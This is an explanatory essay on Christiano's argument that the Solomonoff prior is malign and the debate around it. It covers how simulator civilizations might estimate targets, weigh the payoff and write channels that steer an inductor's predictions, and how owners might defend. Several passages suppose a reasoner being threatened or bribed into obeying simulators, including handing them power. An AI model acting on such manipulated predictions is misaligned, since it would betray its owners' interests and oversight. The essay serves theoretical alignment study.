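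A target that reasons about simulators without running them would avoid this problem. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) argues that Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing" in Christiano's argument and that a more general argument can replace his. If so, the simulators could look for a much wider class of targets and could more plausibly believe that some exist. But calculations based on program length would then describe the target's beliefs only loosely.

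### How could simulators estimate targets they can't find?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, described this sort of target in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. In her allegory, seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being wakes up without memories and wonders why it is itself rather than a milkmaid or some water in the sea, so it develops a science that Kosoy calls metacosmology, which studies which simple universes produce intelligent life and what kinds of civilization arise in them. The being can estimate some statistics for the whole collection of universes, though even it can't predict what happens in any one of them in much detail. It concludes that many simple universes contain civilizations inclined to simulate its exact point of view.

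In the allegory, the target practises metacosmology. The simulators could use it too, to estimate how often civilizations build powerful inductors and what they use them for. Neither party would have to simulate the other. When another participant in the discussion remarked that it is wasteful for an inductor to run hypotheses much smarter than itself, Kosoy answered that the inductor uses a theory to work out what its attacker would do, without literally simulating it.

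In the discussion of Cohen's critique, *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano described how a civilization in the simulators' position might make such estimates. It would pick societies at random, collect the data to which they apply Solomonoff induction, and weight each case by how much leverage the civilization has there and how much it stands to gain. With enough computing power, it could do all this by simulation. Christiano thought it more likely that the civilization would lack that power and would have to replace direct sampling with a scientific project lasting billions of years.

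Simulators can estimate frequencies precisely by sampling, without learning anything about a particular target. Suppose they run a billion societies and find 1,000 that use a suitable model of computation. They can then put the frequency at one in a million, give or take about 3 percent. If they find none, they can be fairly confident that the frequency is below three in a billion. But the sample contains only societies that the simulators have enough computing power to run, and those with inductors powerful enough to take the simulators into account may be far larger. The simulators have to extrapolate from small societies to large ones, with no feedback to correct them.

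One participant in the discussion of Kosoy's review couldn't imagine being more than 95 percent confident in any metacosmological argument, because there would always be doubt about whether this was a sensible way to think. Kosoy attributed this doubt to our not having the theory yet. She asked readers to imagine that metacosmology explained the exact values of some physical constants and that nothing else did. Simulators might well have such evidence for their general theory. It would be weaker evidence that enormous inductors exist, because a theory can explain the constants of one's own universe and still be wrong about what people do with computers in another. But a civilization doesn't need 95 percent confidence to think an attempt is worthwhile.

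Xu's frequencies are guesses and don't come from any such study. He puts the frequency of a favourable universal machine at between one in a million and one in a billion, but says he isn't sure, and offers one in 1,000 for an important decision as a conservative "perhaps". If the two conditions are independent, between one decision in a billion and one in a trillion meets both. Christiano's story also uses one in a million, for societies with something like Turing machines, but only as an illustration, so the match isn't evidence for either figure.

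### Counting simulators and users

Another reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* liked the essay but doubted that its argument held up. The reviewer said that a verbal argument makes it hard to keep track of how many universes full of simulators there are among programs shorter than some length m, and how many people make decisions with the Solomonoff prior among programs shorter than some length n. The reviewer added that these people might even live in the same programs as the simulators, because they need universes that allow huge computations. Xu had anticipated many objections, but he didn't give these numbers.

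The complaint is fair, and Xu's frequencies don't resolve it, because one in a billion of an unknown number is still unknown. But a count might not favour the sceptics. Short programs are scarce. If a universe with simulators takes 128 bits to describe, as Xu estimated, there are at most 2^128 of them at that length, and there could be vastly more universes with users if those take longer programs. Simulators in the few simple universes would then have to divide their attention among many complicated ones. However, dividing a program's weight equally among a quadrillion targets adds only about 50 bits to the description of any one of them, and the intended model also needs bits to pick out its camera.

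Suppose there are 10^20 computers in a universe that are similar to the inductor's, and only one of them is ever used with the prior. The intended model needs about 66 bits to tell that computer from the others. Simulators who are interested only in users of the prior need none of those bits once they have settled on the universe, because there is just one user in it. If all 10^20 computers run inductors, the simulators need the 66 bits as well, and this advantage is gone. So the rarity of inductors can put the simulators further ahead of the intended model while also making it harder for them to know that there is anything to aim at. (Cohen's direct program would gain as much from that rarity as they do.)

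### What is an uncertain target worth?

A civilization can act without being sure that its targets exist if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that if the simulators' picture of other universes is right, people make 10^15 decisions with approximations of the prior. Under Xu's more generous frequencies, a million of these decisions are both important and suitable. Suppose also that the simulators can get a 10 percent share of the prediction in each of the million, that complete control of one target is worth 1 unit to them, and that the whole project uses resources worth 1,000 units.

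The project uses 1,000 units and brings in 100,000 if the picture is right. If the probability of that is q, the expected profit is 100,000q − 1,000 units, which is positive when q is above 1 percent. At 10 percent, the simulators can expect a profit of 9,000 units, even though they will most likely lose their 1,000. Halving q halves the expected return, and an expected-value maximizer treats the doubt as ordinary risk whether it is about physics, alien computer science or the willingness of the target's owners to trust the prediction.

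If favourable machines occur at Xu's less generous frequency of one in a billion, only 1,000 targets remain. But the simulators can concentrate on them, which raises their odds for each target a thousandfold, from 1 to 9 to about 111 to 1. Their share of each prediction rises from 10 to 99 percent, and the project brings in about 991 units. The return has fallen by a factor of about 100, while the number of targets has fallen by a factor of 1,000. The project now returns less than it uses, even at q = 1.

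The penalty for the simulators' program depends on how many civilizations decide to act, not directly on their probability of success. A civilization that sees a chance of one in 1,000 may be just as ready to act as one that is certain. Suppose the ratio of the possible gain to the value of the resources used varies among civilizations, spread evenly over 20 powers of ten, from one ten-billionth to ten billion. If they are all certain that their targets exist, half of them find the project worthwhile, for a penalty of 1 bit. If they all put the chance at one in 1,000, 35 percent still do, and the penalty is 1.5 bits, so doubts about the targets add half a bit. If the ratios were bunched closely around the break-even point, the same doubts could stop nearly all the civilizations.

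It also matters whether the targets share a single uncertainty. If the simulators are sure of their general picture, but each of the million targets has an independent 10 percent chance of existing, they can expect 100,000 real targets, give or take a few hundred. A profit of about 9,000 units is then practically guaranteed. The expected profit is the same as before, but without the 90 percent chance of getting nothing. nostalgebraist's objection concerns a shared uncertainty, because if computable civilizations can't understand inductors large enough to contain them, adding more targets doesn't help.

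### When the chance is tiny or unknown

These sums all need a value for q, and the simulators may have no good way to estimate it. Frequencies among the societies they have simulated give them some evidence, but they may have no such evidence about universes too large to simulate. They could weight possible universes by simplicity, using an approximate Solomonoff prior, but the weights would depend on their choice of universal machine. If translating between two machines takes 100 bits, the weights the two assign to a universe can differ by a factor of up to about 10^30, and the simulators may have no reason to prefer one machine to the other.

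This is deep uncertainty, and decision theorists disagree about how to act under it. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a decision-maker should consider a whole set of probabilities and judge each option by its worst expected outcome. If the simulators can say only that q lies somewhere between 0 and 50 percent, the worst case for the project is a loss of 1,000 units, and they should not undertake it. If they can defend a lower limit of 2 percent, the worst case is an expected profit of 1,000 units, and they should go ahead. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one of the probabilities. Under that rule, civilizations with the same evidence and the same values could reasonably make different choices, and if one in eight went ahead, the penalty would be 3 bits.

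Even a justified probability may be so small that a sensible civilization would ignore it. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argued that people may treat sufficiently improbable outcomes as if they had no chance of happening. He reasoned that people have only one life, and that someone who keeps giving up real goods for tiny chances of enormous ones will almost certainly end up with nothing. His own threshold was about one in two quadrillion.

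That threshold is too low to excuse most sceptics. A civilization that gives nostalgebraist's gap a one-in-a-million chance of existing is still far above it. The threshold also has to apply to the project as a whole. If there are 10^20 possible targets, each with an independent chance of one in 10^16 of being real, the simulators can expect 10,000 real ones, so they would be wrong to dismiss the targets one at a time. Monton's reasoning is more persuasive when the same doubt applies to every target. If the inductors can't exist, or nobody can understand them, every attempt to influence them will fail, so even a civilization that lives for billions of years can't rely on its long shots averaging out.

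Hayden Wilkinson took the opposite side in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Fanaticism here means the view that for any modest good you could have for certain, and any probability above zero, there is some finite good large enough that having that probability of getting it is better. In one of his examples, which resembles the simulators' choice, a donor can either save one person from malaria or fund speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of allowing an immense number of happy lives in the far future.

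Wilkinson defends fanaticism with a series of small trades. It seems reasonable to accept a slightly lower probability for a much larger good. If each trade reduces the probability by 1 percent, about 2,750 trades turn a certainty into a one-in-a-trillion chance. Anyone who considers every trade an improvement but rejects the final gamble has to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson also argues that some ways of resisting fanaticism make the right choice depend on things the choice can't affect, such as how good life was in ancient Egypt.

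If Wilkinson is right, a civilization that cares about other universes and puts no upper limit on how much good there can be shouldn't give up on inductors just because they are unlikely to exist. Its motive would come from careful moral reasoning, which many different civilizations might share. But his argument applies only to civilizations whose values have no such limit, and only if they assign the existence of inductors a probability above zero, which a civilization under deep uncertainty may be unwilling to do. A fanatical civilization would also compare influencing inductors with every other remote chance of an enormous good, and might well find a better one.

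## Would anyone act on a manipulated prediction?

Even simulators who are sure that inductors exist gain nothing unless the inductors' owners act on a false prediction. Owners who have worked through Christiano's argument might refuse to use the prior for anything important, and simulators could foresee that.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu argues from symmetry. How humans reason is some evidence of how civilizations in other universes reason. If we conclude that the prior is malign and stop using it for decisions, others in our position may well do the same. If they do, nobody acts on the prior's predictions, and no civilization has a reason to influence them.

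Christiano's case for the motive depends on a similar inference, from what our civilization might plausibly do to what simulators would do. But that case can hold even if only one civilization in 1,000 resembles us, whereas the symmetry has to hold for nearly everyone who could use the prior.

### Who would still use the prior?

Xu thinks the symmetry breaks if some universes never notice the danger, or if their inhabitants can't coordinate to avoid using the prior. His example is a universe with so much computing power that people could start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody discovered it. On Earth, by contrast, about fifty years passed between Solomonoff's proposal and Christiano's warning, and nobody could run a good approximation in the meantime.

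Those people would also be unusually good targets. If nostalgebraist is right, only an enormously powerful inductor could run the simulators' program long enough to reach their message, and such inductors are most likely to exist where computing power is plentiful.

Other users might understand the danger and go ahead anyway. Xu discusses Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could throw a "hail mary" by using the prior to construct the goal that will govern its future. Few decisions could matter more to simulators, so Xu expects the resulting goal to represent the values of some simulated universe. If civilizations bargain with each other, the goal might also include a fraction of human values. People who otherwise expected to lose everything might accept that outcome.

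A more optimistic commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* expected the first artificial superintelligences to reason with rough heuristics and common sense, as humans do, and to ignore such schemes for the same reasons. The commenter also expected them to rediscover the problem of malign priors and design something better than Solomonoff's prior before any of their successors adopted a formal method of reasoning. This is plausible for minds that become powerful by thinking well, but less so for a civilization that simply has a huge computer and a short program to run on it.

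Even if most civilizations are cautious, simulators can target the careless ones if they can tell them apart. Another commenter on the same post suggested that a civilization that directly asks its inductor for a blueprint for safe superintelligence may not be very smart, and that simulators might need far fewer resources to take it over.

### Does universal abstention last?

Suppose that simulators can't tell owners who trust their inductor's predictions from owners who don't. The simulators lose 1 unit by manipulating a prediction and gain 1,000 if the owners trust it. The owners gain 1 unit by following an honest prediction and lose 99 by following a manipulated one. These numbers are only illustrative. Each side has to choose without seeing the other's choice.

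| | Simulators manipulate | Simulators don't manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| **Owners trust the prediction** | Owners −99, simulators +999 | Owners +1, simulators 0 |
| **Owners abstain** | Owners 0, simulators −1 | Owners 0, simulators 0 |

If all the owners abstain, simulators would waste their unit by manipulating predictions, so they leave the prior alone. But then each owner can safely trust it and gain 1. Once more than one owner in 1,000 trusts the prior, simulators gain by manipulating predictions again. Once they manipulate more than 1 percent of predictions, owners do better to abstain. The game's only equilibrium is a mixture in which one owner in 1,000 trusts the prior and simulators manipulate 1 percent of the predictions.

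If manipulation took ten times the resources, owners would trust the prior ten times as often. Simulators would still manipulate 1 percent of predictions, because that rate depends only on what the owners stand to gain and lose.

Owners do gain something by being cautious. In Christiano's example, where simulators start with odds of 1,000 to 1, a penalty of about 17 bits would limit them to 1 percent of the combined weight. But owners could do better than all abstaining. If they all reason alike, as Xu's argument supposes, each could trust the prior with a probability of one in 2,000. Simulators would then expect to gain half a unit for each unit they put in, so they wouldn't attempt manipulation, and the few owners who did use the prior would get unmanipulated predictions.

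Unwary owners undermine the symmetry argument. If more than one owner in 1,000 will trust the prior whatever happens, manipulation is always worthwhile, and cautious owners can do nothing about it except keep abstaining. If the gain were a billion units instead of 1,000, one unwary owner in a billion would be enough. So the argument works only if owners across universes are very cautious or the gain isn't much larger than the resources manipulation takes.

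Christiano gave a related reply in 2018 to the blogger X4vier, who doubted that simulators would bother when so many rivals with opposing values would be competing for the same measly influence. Christiano answered that if no one has manipulated the prior, a civilization has a reason to start, because it would gain a great deal of influence. If the influence is measly because others have already taken it, he argued, then the prior is malign and X4vier has conceded the point. He agreed that returns fall as more civilizations join in, but he thought they would stop joining only when manipulators held most of the prior's weight.

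Suppose that each manipulator has as much weight as all the honest programs together, that complete control is worth 1,000 units of resources, and that joining uses 1. With n manipulators, each has a share of 1/(n + 1), so joining is worthwhile until there are 999 of them, who together hold 99.9 percent of the weight. If only one owner in 100 trusts the prior, the number falls to 9, but they still hold 90 percent. Manipulation stops only when fewer than one owner in 500 trusts the prior, since even a lone manipulator gets only half the weight. Christiano's reply therefore works well against an objection about rivals, but less well if owners would respond to all this manipulation by abstaining.

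### Can owners wait until the prior is safe?

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that owners might be able to keep the prior if they feed the inductor enough data before they ask it for anything. In any world that a program can generate, a Solomonoff inductor with enough data predicts as well as the best program. Simulators who keep making false predictions lose their influence, so Wentworth concluded that the problem must eventually go away. He noted that nobody can know how much data is enough, because the amount depends on a constant that no computer can calculate.

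The guarantee limits how often the inductor can be badly wrong. If the shortest program that generates the data is 1,000 bits long, the prior never gives the data a weight below 2^(−1000). Each time the inductor assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to what actually happens, the weight falls by about 10 bits, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the data go on. But the guarantee doesn't limit when these errors can happen, and if the simulators' program and the intended model both predict correctly for a century, their relative weights don't change.

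Christiano replied that manipulation needs only some important decisions on which the inductor's owners can't get feedback, and simulators who can recognize those decisions. The simulators can then predict everything else accurately. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which feedback arrives late. People want to know what someone would conclude after a year of thought in a sealed room, so they ask the inductor to predict the bits that this person will produce. After the year, they feed the real bits into the inductor, and any program that predicted them wrongly loses its weight. This correction comes too late if they have already acted irreversibly on the prediction.

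A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* pointed out that a program with goals could make false predictions about actions that nobody is likely to take, so the predictions might never be tested. If the inductor predicts that a new reactor design would explode, its owners won't build the reactor and will never find out that it would have been safe. The commenter offered perhaps $400 for a convincing explanation of how the limits on prediction error could rule out such programs.

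Christiano conceded that the malignity of the prior isn't important if people can get feedback on all important decisions and have time to recover from a catastrophe. Simulators would then have little to gain by lying, since the owners would discover each lie in time to recover from it. Collecting more data before the first important decision doesn't protect the owners in this way, because simulators can tell the truth until then. Christiano added that the problem was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. In his view, it arises when we are much weaker than the agents inside our own prior, a situation we would want to avoid for other reasons.

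Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but thought its purpose was to tell us which decision is correct. If we can identify the correct decision for every class of problem that simulators could recognize, we can put examples of each class into the data beforehand, and those examples will rule out any program that gives false answers on them. Christiano answered that we would also have to find the relevant examples. If we miss a kind of decision where one mistake is fatal, we learn about it only by making the mistake.

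Wentworth himself pointed out another limit of the guarantee, which is that it covers only worlds a program can generate. This excludes any world whose events depend on a true Solomonoff inductor's predictions. Influential predictions change the data they are meant to predict, so the guarantee is least reliable for the predictions that simulators would most like to control. Wentworth found this hopeful, because he expected the problem to disappear once theorists have a good account of reasoners that are part of the world they predict. Christiano didn't see how that would help, and thought the problem would be the same if a reflective oracle replaced the inductor.

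Cole Wyeth argues in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that, as decisions pass without incident, the owners should eventually learn that they are not in a simulation of the kind that simulators interfere with. He observes that simulators would intervene at moments with short descriptions. These moments become rarer as time goes on, because there are fewer than 2^21 descriptions of 20 bits or less. Wyeth doesn't find this very reassuring, since the fear could last for many years and would be strongest around important decisions.

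The learning can be very slow. Suppose simulators intend to intervene at one of 100 pivotal moments, each equally likely. After 50 have passed without an intervention, their hypothesis has lost half its weight, or 1 bit. After 99, it has lost less than 7 bits, so a hypothesis that started 10 bits ahead is still ahead at the hundredth.

### Choosing the universal machine at random

Owners who can't wait could try to make themselves poor targets. Xu suggests randomizing the prior by letting very precise historical data decide which universal machine to use. For instance, the owners could use the last digits of a million old temperature readings to pick one of a billion machines. To learn which machine the owners had picked, simulators would have to reproduce that history exactly, which might take an enormous amount of computation.

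If civilizations can't find out which machine an inductor uses, they can't concentrate on inductors whose machine favours them, an advantage that Xu put at 20 to 30 bits. He hopes that without this advantage no civilization would care about the inductor's decision. Civilizations could still recognize important decisions, so they would keep the 10 bits that he allowed for importance. Losing 30 bits could be decisive against the intended model if Xu's guesses are right, but it would be trivial in Christiano's example, where the civilizations lead by 400 bits.

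Xu names two assumptions behind the proposal. The first is that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe. Simulators already have to reproduce the data from the inductor's sensor, so the scheme makes manipulation harder only if the old temperature readings are harder to reproduce than that data. The second assumption is that simulators in different universes can't cooperate. If they can, each civilization could imitate the inductor's data without knowing which machine the owners had picked, and the civilizations favoured by that machine could steer the prediction on behalf of the whole group.

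In a discussion with X4vier that bears on the first assumption, Christiano thought that simulators' hardest problem might be data that can be predicted much better with an exact simulation of history, because such simulations take a lot of computation. This could make the true prior benign once it is conditioned on real data. But it wouldn't help a reasoner that can only estimate what the true prior predicts. That reasoner is no better than the simulators at telling whether a simulation matches history exactly, so it can't dismiss the simulators for their small mistakes.

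### Can a reasoner refuse to reward manipulators?

An owner might also adopt a policy of never doing what manipulators want. A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that simulators have nothing to gain from manipulating a reasoner's beliefs if doing so wouldn't change how it acts, so they won't try.

The commenter compared this to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a very accurate predictor offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted you would leave the open one. If you are firmly disposed to leave the open box, you can be nearly certain the million is in the closed one. Likewise, the commenter thought, a reasoner who is firmly disposed to refuse can be nearly certain that nobody is simulating it in the hope of being obeyed.

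Let O be the reasoner's data, W the hypothesis that the data come from the real world, and S the hypothesis that simulators produced them to gain influence. The prior is malign for this reasoner if P(S | O) is greater than P(W | O). The commenter claims that P(S | O, refusal) = 0, because simulators who expect no influence won't produce the data.

Critics in the same discussion replied that a reasoner can't set aside the beliefs its prior gives it, because it needs them to predict what each action would lead to. Manipulated beliefs feel like any other beliefs about the world. One critic described a reasoner going about its daily life when its model of the world suddenly predicts that most of the available actions would be disastrous. The reasoner can't ignore the prediction on the grounds that its beliefs have been manipulated, since that would be another belief from the same prior. The critic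 asked what it would even mean to ignore the simulators. The commenter couldn't give a precise answer and said that the theory behind the proposal had yet to be formalized.

The critics are right that a rule against obeying simulators doesn't help with false forecasts. If an inductor predicts that a dam will burst unless its owners open the gates, the rule doesn't tell the owners whether to open them. The rule is more useful against open threats and promises, which work only if the reasoner believes someone is making them. Even then, it has to deter almost all simulators, because those with a large enough initial advantage can control the prediction even if very few take part.

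Ordinary stubbornness might also keep some people from acting on a manipulated prediction. A participant in the discussion of Kosoy's review was confident that no argument about simulators could make him stab members of his family, because people care more about the relatives in front of them than about abstract hypotheses. Kosoy asked him to suppose he was highly confident that the simulators would send his whole family to hell if he refused, but would bring everyone back to life and send them to heaven if he obeyed. She compared obeying to surgery, which involves cutting people open for their own good.

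He suggested that an AI system could act only on plans that seem good in every way, and otherwise stop and ask a human. Kosoy replied that a system that stops at every tiny conflict would always be stopping. If it tolerates small conflicts, the manipulators' hypotheses outweigh the true one, because the system considers them astronomically more likely. Christiano described a similar problem with confidence thresholds, under which a system holds back when its hypotheses disagree. He thought the thresholds would fail once manipulators had more than 99.9999999 percent of the probability, so for the thresholds to work, the honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of theirs.

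Christiano doubted that any method could rule out the manipulators' hypotheses unless it started from decisions. He proposed that a reasoner should judge each policy by how it affects the things the reasoner values, and use induction only to help do that. Suppose the prior favours the manipulators' universe by 1,000 to 1, and their program predicts that a certain drug is safe. A million lives may depend on the decision if the data come from the real world, but there may be no patients to harm if the data come from the manipulators' universe. The reasoner should then give far more weight to the intended model's prediction, even though that model is probably wrong about the reasoner's experiences.

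This could protect a reasoner whose values are already settled. Christiano warned that a reasoner that learns its values by induction from experience, for instance by predicting what a certain human wants, seems vulnerable again. Simulators could also make something the reasoner values in their universe depend on its decision. One commenter on Wyeth's post imagined a civilization that runs trillions of copies of a reasoner and rewards those that do what it wants. If 99.9 percent of the copies live in such simulations, a reasoner that considers only the direct effects of its actions has good reason to comply.

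The reply was that a reasoner outside the simulations would notice when the promised rewards failed to arrive, though threats could stay credible for longer because a reasoner that always complies never learns whether anyone would carry them out. The commenter answered that the reasoner might discover a broken promise too late, after it had handed power to the simulators or built a copy of them.

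## Could a civilization tell which of its actions would change a prediction?

Simulators who have found an inductor that its owners trust still have to change its predictions. They can do this only through the bits that programs read from the simulators' universe. Cohen argued that no civilization could learn how programs read its universe. If he is right, simulators have no reason to prefer one action to another, however much they want influence.

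### A tape that nobody inside can read

Cohen used a version of the prior that mixes many Turing machines. Each machine reads random bits from an input tape, calculates on work tapes and writes its results on an output tape. A civilization is a pattern on the work tapes. The machine never reads its output tape, so nothing written there affects the civilization. Even if one of the work tapes held an exact copy of the output, the civilization would have no way to tell that it was a copy.

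Those people can learn how the machine changes its work tapes, because those changes are their physics, but this doesn't tell them when the machine writes on its output tape. Cohen's example is a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape. At each step, it reads one binary symbol from each of the three tapes, so there are 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 possible combinations of state and symbols. For each combination, an output instruction makes the machine write 0, write 1 or write nothing. That allows 3^80 (about 10^38) lists of output instructions, which Cohen treated as equally likely.

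Simulators who know everything else about this machine still lack log2(3^80) bits, or about 127. Intelligence doesn't help, because nothing they can observe depends on the missing bits. A civilization that acts on one list has a 1 in 3^80 chance of being right, however it chooses the list. It may discover that state 7 organizes everything important in its world, but the machine is no more likely to write in state 7 than in any other state. Cohen thought that simulators who build a beacon wrongly assume otherwise.

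The 127-bit figure is specific to this example. Cohen later estimated the penalty for guessing the output at 40 bits, then revised it to 25. Christiano also pointed out that none of the 3^80 lists would make the machine print a camera's readings. The machine would need many extra states to locate the camera and translate its signals. The intended model therefore needs a longer output rule than any in Cohen's example, so a penalty for the output rule doesn't by itself put the simulators at a disadvantage.

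### What if the machine swaps 0 and 1?

Cohen's second argument relies on a symmetry. Swapping "write 0" with "write 1" in any machine's output instructions produces a new machine with the same work tapes and the same civilization doing the same things. Cohen's prior gives both machines the same weight, but the second always prints the opposite bit. Cohen asked Christiano to imagine simulators who value a next bit of 1 at 100 and a next bit of 0 at 0, and who care about nothing else. Every action open to them seems to have the same expected value, 50.

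The symmetry is exact only for some versions of the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* observes that a program that reads a cell directly is simpler than one that reads the cell and reverses its value. If the reversal takes 3 extra bits, the direct reading has 8 times the weight of the reversed one, and simulators who write a 1 can expect a value of about 89.

Christiano's reply works even if the symmetry is exact. The simulators in his argument want the inductor to predict a 1 after the particular data it has already seen, not to see more 1s in general. Suppose those data are 010, and the simulators write 0101 into their channel. A machine that reads the channel directly prints 0101. A machine that swaps the two symbols prints 1010, which contradicts the data at the first bit, so the inductor rules that machine out.

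The table below gives an example, with weights in arbitrary units. Other programs give each of four strings a weight of 1, and the simulators' direct and swapped channels each have a weight of 3.

| String | Other programs | Direct channel | Swapped channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 1010 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before the inductor sees any data, the fourth bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as the symmetry requires, because the two strings that end in 1 and the two that end in 0 each have a total weight of 5. Once the inductor has seen 010, only the first two rows remain, and the probability of a 1 is 4/5. If the simulators had written 0100 instead, that probability would be 1/5. So their choice greatly changes the prediction for the person using the inductor, even though it makes no difference to the average over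 all strings.

The swap wastes half of the simulators' weight, a penalty of 1 bit. But the intended model also has a twin that reverses every bit from the camera, so it has the same penalty, and the comparison between the simulators and the intended model doesn't change.

A machine might also ignore one of the simulators' signals. Christiano imagined simulators who send a photon of one frequency for 1 and another for 0. If the machine can respond to each frequency by writing 0, writing 1 or writing nothing, there are nine combinations. Only one turns the simulators' message into 0101, and none turns it into 0100. The wrong combinations print something like 1010, 0000 or 11, and the data rule them out. Simulators who guess wrong therefore lose weight without helping the opposite prediction. Since only one combination in nine works, the penalty is about 3 bits.

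Most of the 127 bits in Cohen's example come from the other 78 instructions, which add about 1.6 bits each. They ensure that the machine writes nothing in any situation that arises naturally. Otherwise, it would print a long string of useless bits before the simulators sent their first photon. A language in which programs print nothing by default could specify the same behavior in far fewer bits.

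Christiano accepted that, under Cohen's prior, simulators can't shift the overall balance between 0s and 1s, for instance by raising the fraction of strings that begin with 1. While looking for a simple case on which they would disagree, Cohen found an exception to his own argument. Suppose simulators want their machine's output to contain a certain 1,000-bit string. They can make this more likely by writing the string down somewhere, because the output probably has a fairly simple relationship to what happens in their world.

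Cohen then withdrew the claim that simulators know nothing about their output. He maintained that the one thing they do know is very slight and gives them only extremely limited and imprecise influence, no matter how intelligent they are.

### Would a program sooner read a beacon or a camera?

Christiano thought it didn't matter that simulators were unlikely to guess their output rule, because the same problem applies to an ordinary camera, whose builder wasn't trying to make it easy for a program to read. Simulators may not know which rule is in use, but they can study which rules are short and put their messages in places those rules would read from.

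He illustrated this with a universe that runs on the rules of the Game of Life. A camera recording in such a universe might sit on a hard drive, stored as patterns of magnetization that are themselves made of enormous numbers of cells, and the drive would be moving. A program would need a great deal of code to follow the drive and turn its patterns into bits. Simulators could instead write the same recording into a single cell, one bit per time step, after what Christiano called an incredibly complex engineering project. The program that reads the cell contains none of that complexity. (He admitted that the Game of Life is an unnatural universe for a Turing machine to produce and is nothing like ours.)

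Simulators could also choose a cell near the universe's first live cells. Christiano argued that more programs read from there than from distant regions, since the share of programs that read from any one region must shrink towards zero as the regions get farther away. Simulators could also copy the recording to many places, which would raise the chance that a program finds it, roughly in proportion to the number of copies. They can use all these methods at once rather than rely on one. If Xu's essay is right that a channel's weight falls exponentially with its complexity, they could get most of the available influence from very small regions of their universe.

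Christiano chose his figures of one rule in 2^1000 for a camera and one in 2^600 for the highest-energy events arbitrarily, as illustrations, so they aren't evidence that simulators have such an advantage. His stronger evidence is a challenge to name a plausible rule for reading a camera that is at least as simple as any rule he could describe for reading something a civilization controls. Cohen didn't name one, but he thought simulators should have to beat his direct program rather than the camera.

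X4vier had earlier raised a related difficulty. Christiano usually answered complaints about unnatural channels by saying that they apply equally to the intended model. X4vier replied that this isn't enough, because nearly all of the intended model's length goes into specifying where its data come from, so simulators can win only if their channel is much easier to specify than a camera. Christiano believed it was, by a huge margin, but conceded that the conclusion fails if a program is more likely to read the camera than the best channel the simulators can control.

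Christiano thought the camera might have two small advantages. It exists earlier in history than the simulators' channels, and its surroundings are emptier. A program that searches for some interesting structure and reads from it would find the camera more easily in a fairly empty world than in one full of the works of an ancient civilization. His tentative rule was that simulators have a large advantage if they devote a larger share of their universe to the project than cameras take up in the inductor's universe, and do so for a larger share of history. If cameras make up one part in 10^30 of one universe and simulators' channels make up one part in 10^20 of another, the difference is a factor of ten billion, or 33 bits.

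### Channels that start too early or run too fast

A program that reads a cell from the first moment of the universe prints a long string of bits before anyone exists to control it. Cohen thought most simple machines would behave this way, because a machine that waits for a civilization needs instructions for recognizing one. Christiano expected simulators to use other channels, including some that produce no output until the simulators create a condition that has never occurred naturally, for example by running an experiment at unprecedented energies.

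Alternatively, the program can start late. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* notes that large numbers can have short descriptions, so waiting adds little to a program's length. An arbitrary moment in the first 10^18 seconds takes about 60 bits to specify, but second 10^18 takes far fewer. Simulators can time their message to start at a round number, while a camera starts recording whenever its owner turns it on. Xu also gives the reply that the intended model has to wait too, since cameras did not exist when the universe began.

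The problem is more serious if a program has to point to a particular simulation that a civilization runs late in its history. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth credits Abram Demski with noticing that such a pointer may be too complicated, so the civilization would have to evolve fairly quickly. Wyeth adds that the simple ways around this seem to have other problems. For instance, a program could search for intelligent life instead of specifying a time, but then it might as well search for the real predictor directly.

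A channel may also run too fast. If a program reads a cell at every tick of the Game of Life, a civilization made of those cells can't work out each bit in time. Xu replies that simulators could calculate the whole message first and broadcast it later. He allows that physics may make it impossible to control a cell that quickly, and in that case he expects them to use the simplest channel they can control.

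### Can simulators learn anything from still existing?

Cohen also considered simulators who assume that somebody is running their machine to make predictions. They could then infer that its output has matched real data so far, since otherwise its owners would have stopped running it. They would also know that the data come from a world with computers. Cohen thought this inference would discourage them from trying to manipulate anything.

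Searching the simple regions of their universe for the source of the output would lead the simulators to the wrong places. If the owners still favour this machine after a lot of data, it is probably one of the simplest machines that print those data. But if the output came from a simple region, a much simpler machine could have printed the same bits. The output would more likely come from the most complicated features of the simulators' world, such as how their society develops. If only one inhabitant in 1,000 cared about influencing the prior, the other 999 would be unlikely to let that person reshape those features.

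Cohen imagined being in this position himself. He thought the best way to influence whoever was watching would be to make his own world develop the way he wanted them to believe theirs would. For example, he might try to show that virtue is rewarded, or that nuclear waste is easy to store cheaply. He thought this was very unlikely to work.

The inference would also give the inhabitants a reason to change nothing. Their output already matches the data, and they don't know why, so any interference is likely to spoil the match. Anyone who proposed a deception would be asking the rest to risk ending their simulation for a small chance of improving somebody else's world. Cohen compared this to suicide and expected most of the population to oppose it.

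Christiano replied that he meant a different case, in which the output hasn't started yet. He thought it much less likely that a universe would happen to print the right data before anyone in it tried to. His reply also answers the point about simple regions. A single cell left undisturbed may produce only simple data, but a civilization can write a complicated recording into it, and there may be no simpler machine that prints that recording.

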